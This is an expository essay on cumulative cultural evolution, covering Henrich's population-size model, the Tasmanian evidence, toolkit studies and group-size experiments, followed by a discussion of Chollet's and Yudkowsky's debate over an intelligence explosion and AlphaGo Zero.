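Henrich chose the Gumbel distribution partly for mathematical convenience. *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography* (Vaesen 2012) tested whether his result depends on that choice. With an ordinary bell curve, smaller populations still sustain less complex skills, but the effect is weaker because exceptional people are rarer. For the same overall variation in skill, a fall from 4,000 learners to 1,000 lowers the expected skill of the best learner by about 1.4β under Henrich's assumption but only about 0.5β with the bell curve. Vaesen concluded that Henrich's explanation still works, but requires a larger fall in population.

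The assumption that everyone copies the best person is more controversial. Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, report simulations with other ways of learning. Population size had no effect on skill when learners copied only their parents or followed the majority, and it had an effect only within a certain range of sizes when they copied people at random. The critics also cite studies of small-scale societies in which people learn mostly from their parents.

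Henrich had considered learning from parents in 2004. If people copy the best person a proportion *p* of the time and their parents otherwise, his equation becomes

Δz̄ = *p*[−α + β(0.577 + ln *N*)]

Change is slower, but the number of learners a skill needs stays the same. This version is generous in assuming that children lose no skill on average when they copy their parents, but the conclusion holds up fairly well even if they do lose some. Learners who copy the most skilled person maintain the top level of skill, so if only half of learners do this, the population has to be at most about twice as large.

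In their 2016 reply to the critics, *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, Henrich, Boyd and colleagues add that studies of small-scale societies support a two-stage process, in which children first learn from their parents and later switch if they see someone doing better. The Aka, foragers in Central Africa, learn from great hunters and prestigious shamans. The critics' own evidence partly supports this process, since it includes Siberian hunter-gatherers who learn from their parents and then refine their skills in several ways, including copying more successful people. It is therefore reasonable to assume that some people seek out better teachers, but not that everyone can find the best one.

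Henrich defends the assumption that everyone learns from the best person as conservative, because a skill that declines even then will decline faster when people choose worse teachers. Vaesen accepted in 2012 that this reasoning holds for explaining a loss. But it doesn't show that a fall in population caused the loss. If people chose their teachers badly enough, a difficult skill might decline in a population of any size.

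The assumption is not conservative when researchers use such a model to explain a gain. In 2009 Adam Powell, Stephen Shennan and Mark Thomas proposed that growing populations led to the Upper Palaeolithic transition, when art, musical instruments and more advanced hunting tools became common. In their simulations, children learn from a parent and may then copy someone more skilled. When Vaesen made the learners choose at random or follow the majority instead, population size no longer had an effect.

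The dates do not clearly support their proposal either. Powell and colleagues used genetic data to estimate when each region became as densely populated as Europe was at the start of its transition. The estimates matched the archaeology in sub-Saharan Africa, North Africa and the Levant, but not in southern, northern or central Asia. Later whole-genome estimates suggest that the African transition began while populations there were shrinking.

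Population size also differs from network size, the number of people a learner can observe. Henrich's equation does not separate them, because every learner can find the most skilled person in the population. Ryan Baldini separated them in a 2015 model. He found that when networks are realistically small, population size usually has little effect on the skill level a population eventually reaches, and that network size and copying errors matter more.

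Another criticism concerns what complexity means. Henrich treats a complex skill as one that is hard to copy. Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes (2014), in *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture*, instead follow the economist Herbert Simon, who thought that something is more complex the more its parts depend on one another. In their simulations, each skill is a string of ones and zeros, and changing one element can alter the value of others. A learner who improves one step of a technique may therefore make other steps worse.

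Querbes and colleagues compared populations of 10 and 500. When a skill had few elements and these were mostly independent, the larger population did better. As the elements became more interdependent, the larger population still produced better individuals but no longer improved more consistently over the generations. Good performers stood out less, so learners were worse at choosing them, and small copying errors undid earlier progress. Population size may therefore matter less for technologies whose parts have to fit together closely.

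### Which losses are certain?

In *The empirical case against the ‘demographic turn’ in Palaeolithic archaeology* (2016), Collard, Vaesen and colleagues challenge the contrast between 24 Tasmanian tools and hundreds on the mainland. Henrich confirmed to them that he took the figures from Jones, who had compared the Tasmanians' tools with a rough guess at the combined total for several mainland peoples. Systematic counts exist for five Aboriginal peoples, though only for tools used to get food:

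| People | Tools | Tool parts |
|---|---|---|
| Tasmanians | 11 | 15 |
| Tiwi | 11 | 14 |
| Groote Eylandt | 13 | 32 |
| Pitapita | 15 | 63 |
| Arrernte | 16 | 42 |

Collard and colleagues conclude that the Tasmanians had one of the simpler toolkits but were not outliers. This is clearly true of the number of tools but less true of the number of parts, since three of the other four peoples had between two and four times as many. Only the Tiwi had as few parts as the Tasmanians. Henrich regards the Tiwi as further support for his model, because about 5,500 of them lived on two islands off northern Australia and had little contact with the mainland. Five peoples are too few to separate the effect of isolation from that of environment.

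Both sides agree that Tasmanians stopped making bone points. But the points were easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end against a rough surface, and Tasmanians went on making harder things, including woven baskets, waterproof shelters, shell necklaces and bark canoes. Henrich describes the canoes as crude rafts that women often had to pull along while swimming, but Vaesen and colleagues call them seaworthy. Rex Greeno, an Aboriginal Tasmanian canoe maker, has built a 4.7-metre replica from early historical descriptions.

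Tasmanians kept building canoes but stopped making bone points, which is a serious problem for Henrich's explanation. If the population was large enough to preserve canoe building, it should have been large enough to preserve bone sharpening. A defender could answer that Tasmanians stopped making the points because they had lost the harder skill of sewing warm clothes. But clothing rarely survives in the ground, so the main evidence that they lost this skill is the disappearance of the points. Changing conditions could also have made warm clothes, and therefore the points, unnecessary.

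The loss of fishing is contested too. Everett Bassett has argued that the fish bones at Rocky Cape came from the stomachs of seals that people had butchered, in which case Tasmanians may never have fished. Henrich replies that seal bones continue in later layers while fish bones do not. Taylor points to historical records suggesting that some Tasmanians ate fish when Europeans arrived. People may also have had good reason not to fish if they had plenty of seals and shellfish. The first farmers in Britain ate no seafood, even near the coast, while their population was probably growing quickly.

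Henrich acknowledged that an older claim, that Tasmanians had forgotten how to make fire, is also doubtful. Tasmanians at the time of European contact had no boomerangs, spear-throwers, nets or fishhooks, but there is no firm evidence that their ancestors on the island had made them. Henrich considers it just as puzzling if they never developed such tools, but in that case the lack of tools would not be an example of skill decaying after a population shrank.

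Henrich and colleagues left Tasmania out of their 2016 reply, saying that the case needed its own paper and that little in the theory depends on it. *The Misuse of a Mathematical Model*, which answers another of Henrich's responses, argues that the model does not fit the Tasmanian evidence and that hunter-gatherer data more generally contradict it.

The Torres Islands, in northern Vanuatu, offer a clearer example of a lost skill. The islanders' ancestors must have arrived in seaworthy canoes. When the anthropologist W. H. R. Rivers worked in the region in the early twentieth century, the islanders had only bamboo catamarans, which were useless for fishing and too flimsy to travel far. The islanders still had suitable materials for canoes. Henrich cites the case but grants that Rivers recorded too little detail to show what caused the loss.

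### Toolkits in other societies

If larger populations sustain more complex technology, the pattern should appear across many societies. Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd tested this in 2010 with the fishing equipment of ten farming and fishing peoples in Oceania. Peoples with larger populations had more kinds of tools, and their tools had more parts on average. This remained true after they accounted for the risk of food shortages and how thoroughly anthropologists had studied each people. Malekula, with about 1,100 people, had 13 kinds of tools, and Hawaii, with about 275,000, had 71. A population 250 times as large had about five and a half times as many kinds of tools, which fits the idea of diminishing returns.

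Collard, Ruttle and colleagues (2013), in *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, extended the test to 40 farming and herding peoples on several continents. They counted all the tools each people used to obtain food, and found that population size accounted for 27% of the variation in the number of tools and 39% of the variation in the number of parts. They used rainfall and temperature to estimate the risk of food shortages, and these did not explain the result. The evidence is more convincing because Mark Collard, who led the study, is also a leading critic of the population-size explanation.

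Neither study shows that population size affects technology through copying, which is the mechanism Henrich proposes. Larger societies tend to have more specialists, such as smiths and carpenters, who have more time to practise their craft. Specialisation could therefore make technology more complex even though it reduces the number of people who learn each craft. Better tools could also lead to larger populations, because they can help a society feed more people.

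Hunter-gatherers do not show the same pattern. By 2016, researchers had published six studies that compared population size with another explanation for their technology, and none of them supported population size:

- Two studies used the same sample of 20 peoples from around the world. The risk of food shortages best predicted the complexity of their toolkits.
- Among 85 peoples in western North America, the total number of tools and techniques varied with environmental risk but not with population size.
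- In a sample of 49 peoples, population size was at first correlated with some measures of technology, but the correlations disappeared when the researchers took account of risk and of how often people moved.
- In Texas, the number of types of stone point changed with global temperature between 13,000 and 400 years ago, and not with population.
- In central California, people switched from nets to hooks and lines between about 950 and 700 years ago, while the population was falling. The switch was fast and the hooks were a new design, which suggests that people adapted to new conditions. A gradual loss of skill should have been slow and should have led them back to an older method.

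The risk explanation is that people who often face shortages make more specialised tools, which tend to have more parts. A hunter who may get only one chance at a seal, for example, needs a harpoon designed for hunting seals.

The six studies are not independent tests, because two used the same data and Collard was an author of four. Henrich and colleagues also object that the studies measured the wrong population. The theory concerns everyone who shares information, and hunter-gatherers often learn from neighbouring groups, so the size of one named group may be a poor measure of how many people share information.

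Collard and colleagues answer that most of the studies obtained their population figures the same way as the studies of farmers, which Henrich accepts. They also point out that hunter-gatherer toolkits tend to be more complex in poorer environments, where populations are usually smaller. Henrich's objection would therefore require networks to be larger where people are scarcer. That is possible, because people who face frequent shortages may keep up distant friendships as insurance, but these studies did not measure such ties.

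There may also be a real difference between farmers and hunter-gatherers. In 2013, Collard and colleagues suggested that hunter-gatherers might share information more freely, or that population size might matter only above a threshold. The largest hunter-gatherer group in the earlier sample had about 12,000 people, and many of the farming peoples were far larger. A simpler possibility, suggested by the logarithm in Henrich's model, is that each additional person matters less as a population grows. The effect would then be easy to see between peoples of 1,000 and 275,000 but hard to detect between peoples of 1,000 and 5,000, especially when their environments also differ.

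More recent work has not settled the question. *Expanding the causal menu* (2024) reports growing support for the view that risk predicts the complexity of hunter-gatherers' toolkits better than population density does. Laboratory experiments can control how many people a learner sees, but the most useful field evidence for testing the theory as a whole would be a count of the people each toolmaker learned from.

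## Experiments on group size and cumulative improvement

Laboratory experiments on group size often use a transmission chain. The first generation of participants makes something, such as a paper plane. The second generation studies the result, tries to do better and leaves its own work for the third. Researchers then compare chains in which each learner sees one earlier person's work with chains in which each learner sees several people's. In Caldwell and Millen's early experiments, which included the spaghetti towers, people joined and left groups of four one after another, according to *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture*.

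These experiments can test whether access to more people helps learners improve something. Because a generation lasts minutes and most participants are university students, the results cannot show how many people it takes to preserve a real technology.

### Experiments that favour larger groups

In 2013 the evolutionary biologist Maxime Derex and colleagues published an experiment in which 366 male students played a computer game. They played in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16, according to Science News Explores' *Bigger groups make better tools*. After watching a video demonstration, each student drew an arrowhead or a fishing net in each of 15 rounds, and the game scored the tool by how much food it would catch. Nets could earn more but were harder to make. After every round, players saw their teammates' scores and could study how one of them had made his tool. The same people stayed throughout,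 unlike in a transmission chain.

Most players began with worse tools than those in the video. By the end, groups of 8 and 16 were making tools at least as good. These two sizes did about equally well, so the benefit of larger groups may level off.

Larger groups were also more likely to keep making nets, but critics disputed what this meant. Andersson and Read (2014), in *Group size and cultural complexity*, reanalysed the data and concluded that larger groups had done worse, because more of them had given up nets than the behaviour of people in small groups would predict. Derex (2014), in *Derex et al. reply*, estimated that a person playing alone would have an 80% chance of making only arrowheads by the last round. If players act independently, the chance that nobody in a group of *n* makes nets is then 0.8 to the power of *n*. The table compares this prediction with what happened.

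| Group size | Number of groups | Groups with no nets in the last round | Number expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15 | 8 | 9.6 |
| 4 | 12 | 5 | 4.9 |
| 8 | 12 | 2 | 2.0 |
| 16 | 12 | 1 | 0.3 |

The prediction fits well. Individuals in large groups were slightly more likely to make nets, but chance could explain that difference. Large groups kept nets mainly because they had more members who might go on making them. Derex regards this sampling effect as the main way group size affects culture. It can preserve a skill, but it does not by itself produce tools better than the ones in the video. To improve on those tools, players also had to recognise good designs and build on them.

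*Sociality influences cultural complexity* (Muthukrishna, Shulman and colleagues, 2014) reports two experiments that used transmission chains of ten generations. In the first, participants learned to use image-editing software from one or five people in the previous generation. Skill improved over the generations only when participants learned from five people. The second experiment began with people trained to tie difficult knots. Skill then declined, as Henrich's equation predicts for small populations, and it declined faster when participants learned from only one person. In the last generation of both experiments, everyone who had learned from five people outperformed those who had learned from one.

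Kempe and Mesoudi (2014), in *An experimental demonstration of the effect of group size on cultural accumulation*, found a similar difference with jigsaw puzzles. Chains improved when each generation saw three earlier attempts but not when it saw only one. Jigsaws suit groups particularly well, though, because a learner can combine the sky one person has finished with the trees another has finished.

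Derex and Mesoudi, in *Cumulative Cultural Evolution within Evolving Population Structures* (2020), counted five experiments, by four research teams, in which larger groups did better. They noted that many of these experiments let learners combine several people's work, whereas in Henrich's model each learner copies one person. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence for a general benefit of group size than for his model.

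### Paper planes and the cost of looking at everything

Caldwell and Millen (2010) found that paper planes flew no further when learners could study two or three earlier planes instead of one. However, everyone had the same total time, so learners with more planes had less time to study each. Fay, De Kleine and colleagues corrected this in a much larger experiment with 543 students, reported in *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* (2019).

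Each participant had five minutes to fold a sheet of A4 paper into a plane and then threw it three times from a chair, with the longest flight counting. From the second generation on, participants studied one, two or four planes from the previous generation, for 90 seconds each, and saw how far each had flown. For comparison, 31 people worked alone and made eight planes, studying their own previous plane each time.

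| Planes studied | Number of chains | Change in distance from first to eighth generation |
|---|---|---|
| One's own previous plane | 31 | +1.38 m |
| One | 16 | +1.21 m |
| Two | 8 | +0.22 m |
| Four | 8 | −0.23 m |

The larger groups had the advantages the theory predicts. Their planes varied more, and the best plane in their first generation flew further. But the larger groups did not reliably improve.

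The result from Fay and colleagues most likely differs from those of the earlier studies because their learners could not choose what to look at. In the arrowhead game, players could go straight to a high-scoring teammate. In the knot experiment, learners saw everyone's scores, and most chose to watch only one person. Fay and colleagues made learners study every plane, good or bad. Derex and Mesoudi object that this removes the learner's freedom to copy the best person, which is essential to Henrich's model. That is a fair defence of the model, but the experiment still shows that having more examples is not enough.

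Fay and colleagues suggest that four planes overloaded people's working memory, which can hold about four items at once. People had to remember at least three things about each plane: its shape, how to fold it and how far it flew. To test this, the researchers rated how similar planes in successive generations looked. In every condition, people copied good planes more closely than bad ones, but overall similarity was lower in the larger groups.

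This measure probably exaggerates the loss of transmission fidelity. The researchers rated 1,449 pairs of photographs, the exact number needed to compare each plane with every plane its maker had studied. Someone who perfectly copied the best of four planes could still get low ratings for similarity to the other three. Average similarity would then fall in larger groups even if people copied just as accurately. Planes in the larger groups also had more folds, so learners may have combined features of several planes into designs that were harder to copy. It is therefore less certain why the planes failed to improve, although they clearly did fail to.

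### Keeping different solutions alive

Letting everyone copy the best work has its own drawback. Derex and Boyd (2016), in *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*, asked 144 students in groups of six to develop a remedy for a virtual virus. Players started with six ingredients and combined three at a time, which gave 56 possible combinations. Two of these each unlocked a new ingredient that started a separate path, A or B. Good combinations on either path unlocked further ingredients. After the third step, a player could go further only by combining ingredients from both paths.

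In 12 fully connected groups, everyone saw everyone else's results after each of the 72 trials. The other 12 groups were partly connected. Each consisted of three pairs, and players saw only their partner's results for the first 36 trials. After that, players took turns visiting another pair for three trials.

Half of the fully connected groups reached the third step on path A, and a third reached it on path B, but none reached both. Seven of the 12 partly connected groups reached both, and all seven then combined them. The fully connected groups were ahead at first. When someone found a useful ingredient, other players usually adopted it within two trials, and the whole group moved on to the same path. Going back to try the other path would have meant accepting lower scores for a while. These groups found their best remedy after 35 trials on average and then made no further progress.

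In three of the five partly connected groups that failed, all three pairs happened to take the same path despite their isolation. In the other two, pairs started on different paths, but the less successful pairs abandoned theirs after seeing higher scores elsewhere. Contact between groups therefore helps most when each group has had time to develop something worth combining.

Derex and Boyd designed the game so that success required both paths, but many problems don't require this. Winter Mason and Duncan Watts found in 2012 that better-connected groups did better at searching a map for its most rewarding spot. In their task, a player stuck in a poor area could jump anywhere at any time, so early choices mattered less. The remedy game also made copying effortless, which protected the isolated pairs from the kind of skill loss that Henrich describes in Tasmania. Derex and Boyd expect that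 in real societies the best level of connection balances the risk of losing skills against the risk of losing variety. An intermediate level also worked best in a simulation reported in *Divide and conquer* (Derex, Perreault and Boyd, 2018).

Splitting a population helps only in some models. In the simulation of migration and invention in *Greater than the sum of its parts*, one population of 50 people accumulated about 40,000 tools, but two isolated populations of 25 accumulated about 8,000. The simulated people keep inventing at the same rate however good their tools are, so a large population never gets stuck on one approach. Partial isolation is useful because real people tend to stop exploring when they see something that works.

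### Can a device improve without anyone understanding it?

Muthukrishna and Henrich argue that people can produce and use complex techniques without knowing why they work. In 2019 Derex, Jean-François Bonnefon, Boyd and Mesoudi tested this with a wheel that rolled down a one-metre track. The wheel had four spokes, each with a weight that participants could set at any of 12 positions, giving 20,736 possible arrangements. Weights near the axle make a wheel easier to turn, and weights placed unevenly can give it a better start. The fastest wheels balanced these two effects.

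Participants formed 14 chains of five. Each person had five attempts and passed on the last two arrangements and their speeds. Average speed rose from about 124 metres an hour in the first generation to 146 in the fifth, out of a possible 154. After their attempts, participants predicted which wheel in each of ten pairs would be faster. The average score was 4.6 in the first generation and 4.5 in the last, so people's understanding had not improved along with the wheels.

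In another 14 chains, participants could also pass the next person a written theory of how the wheel worked, but their wheels improved no faster. Most of the theories were incomplete or wrong, and only 6 of the 56 people who inherited a theory got one that covered both effects. People who inherited a theory about one effect understood that effect better but the other one worse, apparently because they tried fewer wheels that would have revealed it.

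The results do not show that people were searching blindly, since participants tended to put more weight towards the top and front of the wheel, which helps it start. They had some useful intuitions that the test may not have fully captured. The experiment also had no comparison group of people who made all 25 attempts alone. In the paper-plane study, people working alone improved as much as chains with one model, and the same might have happened with the wheel. In 2021, François Osiurak and colleagues challenged the result more directly when they partly repeated the experiment and found that understanding did increase as the wheels got faster. The original result therefore shows at most that a device can improve without better understanding, not that technology usually improves this way.

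In an earlier experiment, Derex and Boyd (2015, *The foundations of the human cultural niche*) compared how well people and simple learning programs made virtual objects. Human reasoning contributed a lot to innovation, but groups still made more complex objects than any isolated person could in the same time.

A newer experiment with the wheel examined more closely what happens when people inherit an explanation. In *Social learning preserves both useful and useless theories by canalizing learners' exploration* (2025), Derex, Bonnefon and colleagues divided 200 people into five equal groups. One group received no theory. The others received a theory that was correct, covered only one of the two effects, or was misleading. Everyone then had five attempts, earning money for faster wheels, before choosing a final arrangement and writing their own theory.

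None of the 40 people without a theory worked out the correct one, but 45% of those who received it wrote it down at the end. Of those who received the misleading theory, 30% repeated it, compared with nobody in the group without a theory. People in every group kept experimenting, trying almost five different arrangements in five attempts. But those given a theory mostly tried arrangements that fitted it, and so rarely saw evidence against it.

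People who received the correct theory also made faster wheels than those who received none, as did people who were told only to keep the weights near the axle. Good explanations can therefore speed up improvement. The 2019 chains may have gained nothing from passing on theories because so few of their theories were good. However, all the participants in the 2025 study worked alone, and a group whose members had inherited different theories might have found the errors sooner.

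### Improving a principle and finding a new one

Derex (2022) argues in *Human cumulative culture and the exploitation of natural phenomena* that the wheel and most other laboratory tasks test only one of two kinds of cumulative culture. In Type I, people get better at using physical effects they already exploit. In Type II, they begin to exploit a new effect.

Suppose chimpanzees sharpen spears by biting them. They could learn to bite more skilfully, but biting crushes and dampens the wood, which limits how sharp the spear can get. A stone flake can make a sharper point because it cuts the fibres. Sharper points break more easily, so makers have to compromise between sharpness and strength until someone discovers that fire hardens wood. Each such discovery raises the limit and starts another period of gradual improvement. Bicycles developed in the same way. When the pedals drove the front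 wheel directly, makers built larger and larger front wheels to go faster, until the bicycles became dangerously unstable. The chain drive then allowed bicycles to go fast without a large wheel.

Type I can proceed with little understanding. Over several centuries, the sound holes of the violin and its ancestors changed from circles to the modern *f* shape, which made air resonance twice as efficient at producing sound. The rate of change is consistent with makers copying slightly inaccurately and people keeping the instruments that sounded more powerful.

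Type II can also begin with an accident, as when an animal playing with stones cracks a nut. But many effects bring no immediate reward. Bending a springy branch and letting go, for example, catches no food. To invent a bow, someone has to see that the effect could be useful and spend time combining it with other things before it brings any benefit. Derex thinks this requires causal reasoning and the ability to pursue a distant goal.

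This distinction limits what we can conclude about human technology from the 2019 experiment. Every arrangement of the wheel was available from the start, so a newcomer could have found the best one by luck. The remedy game comes closer to Type II because some ingredients became available only after earlier discoveries. But the researchers had chosen the 16 new ingredients in advance, and the game announced each discovery, so nobody had to recognise the value of something that seemed useless. Derex expects larger groups to help with Type II as well, since they should notice more effects and forget fewer of them, but these experiments have not tested that directly.

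### When more minds help

A larger group helps if learners can find the best work without evaluating all of it. Fay and colleagues cite experiments in which people developed new communication systems through a series of paired conversations. Larger populations produced systems that were more effective and easier to learn. Each person had to judge only one alternative at a time, but good ones could still spread through the whole population.

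Learners also need to be able to tell which versions are better. One study found that larger populations did not have more complex folk tales. Derex and Mesoudi reply that we should not expect them to, because a simple story may convey its meaning as well as a complicated one. A paper plane's flight distance or a net's catch gives much clearer feedback, and the feedback on real inventions is often in between.

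As knowledge accumulates, each generation has more to learn before it can add anything. In one experiment that Derex describes, participants made axes, used them to cut down trees and turned the logs into totem poles. Those who inherited more knowledge spent more time recreating what earlier people had made and had less time to invent. A larger population can avoid this problem if its members specialise. The average Hollywood film involved about eight people in the 1910s and about 604 in the 2000s, while the number of different jobs rose from about seven to 283. Some of that increase may reflect fuller credits, but no single person could now learn all the skills a large film requires.

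But specialists have to be able to work together. *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* (2022) describes variety in what people know as the factor with the most potential to increase innovation, but also as hard to use. People with different knowledge have more to combine, but they may find it harder to understand one another. As knowledge grows, a population's ability to innovate depends less on how many people each learner can copy and more on how well people can use what others know without learning it all themselves.

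## Chollet's argument against an intelligence explosion

In an essay of 27 November 2017, François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the programming library Keras, argued that AI will not cause an intelligence explosion. He used the idea that if inventions come from populations of people who learn from one another, a single very clever machine might not achieve much by itself. He first called the essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, but his website now lists it with "implausibility" in the title.

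The idea Chollet opposes comes from the mathematician I. J. Good, whom Salvaggio (2026) quotes in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*. In 1965 Good imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine that far surpasses every person at all intellectual activities. Because designing machines is one of these activities, he argued, such a machine could design even better ones and leave human intelligence far behind. Eliezer Yudkowsky popularised the term "recursive self-improvement" for this process. He answered Chollet almost line by line in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded.

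Chollet's argument has five steps:

1. Intelligence depends on its situation. A mind solves particular problems with a particular body, surroundings and upbringing, so no intelligence is truly general.
2. Most human intelligence is externalized. It lies in books, computers, mathematics and other people more than in any one brain.
3. People's surroundings, not their brains, limit what they can achieve.
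4. Civilization already improves itself recursively, because people use their tools to build better ones, but its progress is roughly linear.
5. Better artificial brains would therefore join this process without changing its pace.

Chollet compares improving a brain to speeding up a factory's conveyor belt, which he says does not raise output by itself. That is true if another machine is slower, but if the belt is the slowest part, speeding it up raises output however many other machines the factory needs. Brains can likewise depend on tools and surroundings and still be what limits progress, so Chollet needs separate evidence that they are not.

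### Is any intelligence general?

Chollet cites the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no problem-solving method beats random chance when averaged over all possible problems. He adds that an octopus's intelligence is specialised for being an octopus and a human's for being human, so a human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days.

Yudkowsky accepts the theorem but thinks it is irrelevant, because most of the problems it averages over have no pattern to learn. He illustrates this with Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for predicting a coin that may be biased. After *M* heads and *N* tails, the rule gives the probability of heads on the next toss as

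(*M* + 1) / (*M* + *N* + 2)

After 150 heads and 75 tails, for example, Laplace's rule gives heads a probability of about two thirds. The rule does no better than always predicting 50% if the coin is fair, but it can learn any bias, while a method that always predicts 73% works for only one kind of coin. People are more general still. They can notice that a sequence keeps repeating heads, tails, tails, whereas Laplace's rule would keep giving heads a probability of about one third.

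Some methods therefore work on a wider range of real-world problems than others, and an intelligence explosion would need only this kind of generality. *The Impossibility of the Intelligence Explosion*, a post on the forum LessWrong, likewise points out that a machine could be helpless in a completely random universe and still outperform people in this one.

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, doubt that humans are general, and call artificial general intelligence (AGI) a flawed concept for describing the future of AI. However, a machine would need to be good at AI research, not at everything, to start the loop that Good described. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that automating AI research would not be enough to make a machine superhuman at everything else.

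### What a child's need for culture implies

Chollet cites feral children as evidence that intelligence is externalized. He writes that these children, who grow up in the wild without human company, effectively become animals and can no longer learn language. Stories about feral children are poor evidence because such children have often also suffered neglect. The Nicaraguan homesigners are a better case. They lack some abilities that other people have, but they are sociable adults whose lives are far from those of animals.

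Yudkowsky replies that needing an input does not show how much information the input contains. The brain's visual areas develop badly without light, but most of the information about how to see is not in the light. Genes can evolve to rely on anything that is always present, and children have always grown up around other people. He suggests that if one child in ten had grown up in darkness, another way to wire the visual system might have evolved, perhaps with the retina sending it simple made-up shapes.

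He is right that a child's need for culture does not show how much of the mind culture supplies. Heyes's tests of poverty and wealth of the stimulus address this question. The ability to read, at least, clearly comes from culture.

But even if culture supplies most of what makes people intelligent, this does not obviously count against an intelligence explosion, because a machine can learn from culture too. Language models, for example, can predict what a character with a false belief will do because the relevant patterns are in text that people wrote. A machine that learned from everything people have published would start with much of what civilization knows.

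It would lack whatever nobody has written down. On his blog Noahpinion, the economist Noah Smith gives the example of the German company Zeiss, which makes extraordinarily smooth mirrors for chipmaking machines using many small techniques spread among its employees. No one person knows them all, and the employees are not always aware of the ones they use. Smith thinks AI could learn such techniques from cameras and sensors in factories, but it could collect this information only as fast as people work.

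### Gifted individuals and crowds

Chollet argues that people with exceptionally high IQs don't have exceptional power over their circumstances, as they would if intelligence were decisive. In an interview excerpted in AI Podcast Clips' *Many People are Einstein but in the Patent Clerk Days*, he adds that many people may be as clever as Einstein but never meet the right problem at the right time.

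Yudkowsky answers that differences between people do not limit what minds are possible. Nobody has ever had a brain 100 times larger or 10,000 times faster than average. Sexual reproduction also means that people share nearly all their mental machinery. If a new ability needed ten genes, and half the population carried each one, only about one person in 1,000 would have all ten, so natural selection would have little chance to favour the combination. Complex abilities therefore evolve from parts that almost everyone already has.

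In *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, Crivello draws the opposite lesson from Einstein's life. Many physicists of the time had university posts, more time and better colleagues, yet a patent clerk discovered special relativity. On this view, circumstances decide what most people can do, but brains are what limit progress at the frontier of knowledge. The two anecdotes don't settle much, because they show only that neither talent nor good circumstances are enough on their own.

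Yudkowsky argues that one mind can outdo many, citing a chess game that Garry Kasparov, then world champion, played in 1999 against thousands of people on the internet. Four strong young players advised the crowd, which discussed each position in an online forum and chose its moves by vote. Kasparov won. Yudkowsky attributes this partly to the slowness of speech and writing, which stops a thousand brains from working like one brain a thousand times larger. Crivello mentions a similar case in which 1.2 million people jointly controlling a Pokémon video game took 394 hours to finish it, compared with about 25 for a child playing alone.

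These are fair examples of how badly crowds can coordinate, but they are poor tests of a collective brain. Henrich and Muthukrishna think that people improve a skill by copying good performers over many years. They do not claim that a crowd voting on each move will beat its best member. Kasparov had learned from generations of chess players, so the game shows that one person who has absorbed a culture's knowledge can beat a large group that has mostly absorbed less of it.

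Chollet also thinks that communication holds groups back, but he expects the same problem inside a machine, because a brain with cleverer parts would have more trouble coordinating them. Yudkowsky objects that the same reasoning would prove that humans cannot be much cleverer than chimpanzees. He adds that the word "individual" adds nothing to Chollet's argument, since a hundred AI agents working together could set off an intelligence explosion as well as one could. If so, showing that progress comes from populations would not rule out an explosion, because the population could consist of machines.

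### How much would faster thinking help?

According to Chollet, brains were "never a significant bottleneck in the AI-design process". Yudkowsky guesses that if AI researchers could think 1,000 times faster but had only ordinary computers for their experiments, AI would progress about 50 times faster, partly because they would choose smaller and quicker experiments.

That guess assumes a lot. If a research project is half thinking and half waiting for experiments, even infinitely fast thinking can only double its pace. For thinking 1,000 times faster to speed up a project 50 times, everything other than thinking must take only about 2% of the project's original time. Choosing smaller experiments could reduce that share, but not necessarily that far. Chollet's conclusion holds only if thinking takes almost none of the time, which is even harder to believe. Between these extremes, faster thinking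 would speed up research substantially, but experiments would still limit the pace.

### AlphaGo Zero

Yudkowsky's main example of a machine doing without human culture is AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go. Go masters learn from older players and from records of earlier games. A person who had to work out the game alone, however talented, would lose to a modern professional. AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the champion Lee Sedol by four games to one in March 2016, also began by learning from human games.

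David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind described AlphaGo Zero in October 2017. They gave it the rules of Go but no human games, so at first it played at random. For each position, its neural network estimated who would win and gave each possible move a probability. Before each move, the program used these estimates to search possible continuations, and it usually found a better move than the network alone would have chosen. The researchers then trained the network to predict the moves the search had selected and the eventual winner. As the network improved, so did the search, which gave the network better moves to learn from.

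In three days, AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself. It then won all 100 games against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee. A larger version trained for 40 days and won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, a stronger program that had beaten leading professionals.

This refutes the idea that no single system can quickly surpass a civilization's accumulated knowledge of a subject. It also refutes the idea that the best human performance shows the limit of what a mind can do. Yudkowsky sees no sharp difference between Go and more general problems, and so no strong reason why a more general program could not similarly surpass people at reasoning and scientific research.

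Chollet could reply that AlphaGo Zero was a product of civilization. It learned Go without inherited knowledge of the game, but it relied on inherited knowledge of computing, in the form of advanced chips and methods that people had developed over decades. As Yudkowsky acknowledges, it also wasn't an example of recursive self-improvement in Good's sense. The program got better at Go, but it did not change its learning method, which people had designed.

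### From Go to research

Go has exact rules, can be simulated perfectly and has a clear result at the end of every game. AlphaGo Zero played about 19 games a second during its three days of training. Most sciences offer nothing similar, because experiments take time and researchers often disagree about what the results mean.

In the "Future of AI" chapter of his textbook *Deep Learning with Python*, Chollet considers the problem of landing a rocket on the moon. He thinks a neural network that learned only by trial and error might need tens of thousands or even millions of launches, whereas people can work out the physics and succeed in one or a few. The example shows why AlphaGo Zero's method would not suit rocketry, but it applies less well to newer models, which can learn physics from text before they try anything.

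Even a program trained on exact feedback can have gaps in its skill. In 2023, researchers trained a program to look for weaknesses in KataGo, a superhuman Go program that had also learned by playing itself. Their program found a way to trick KataGo into letting a large group of its stones be surrounded. Kellin Pelrine, an amateur player on the team, learned the trick and won 14 of 15 games against KataGo without a computer's help. KataGo had played millions of games, but apparently few in which its opponent tried anything like this.

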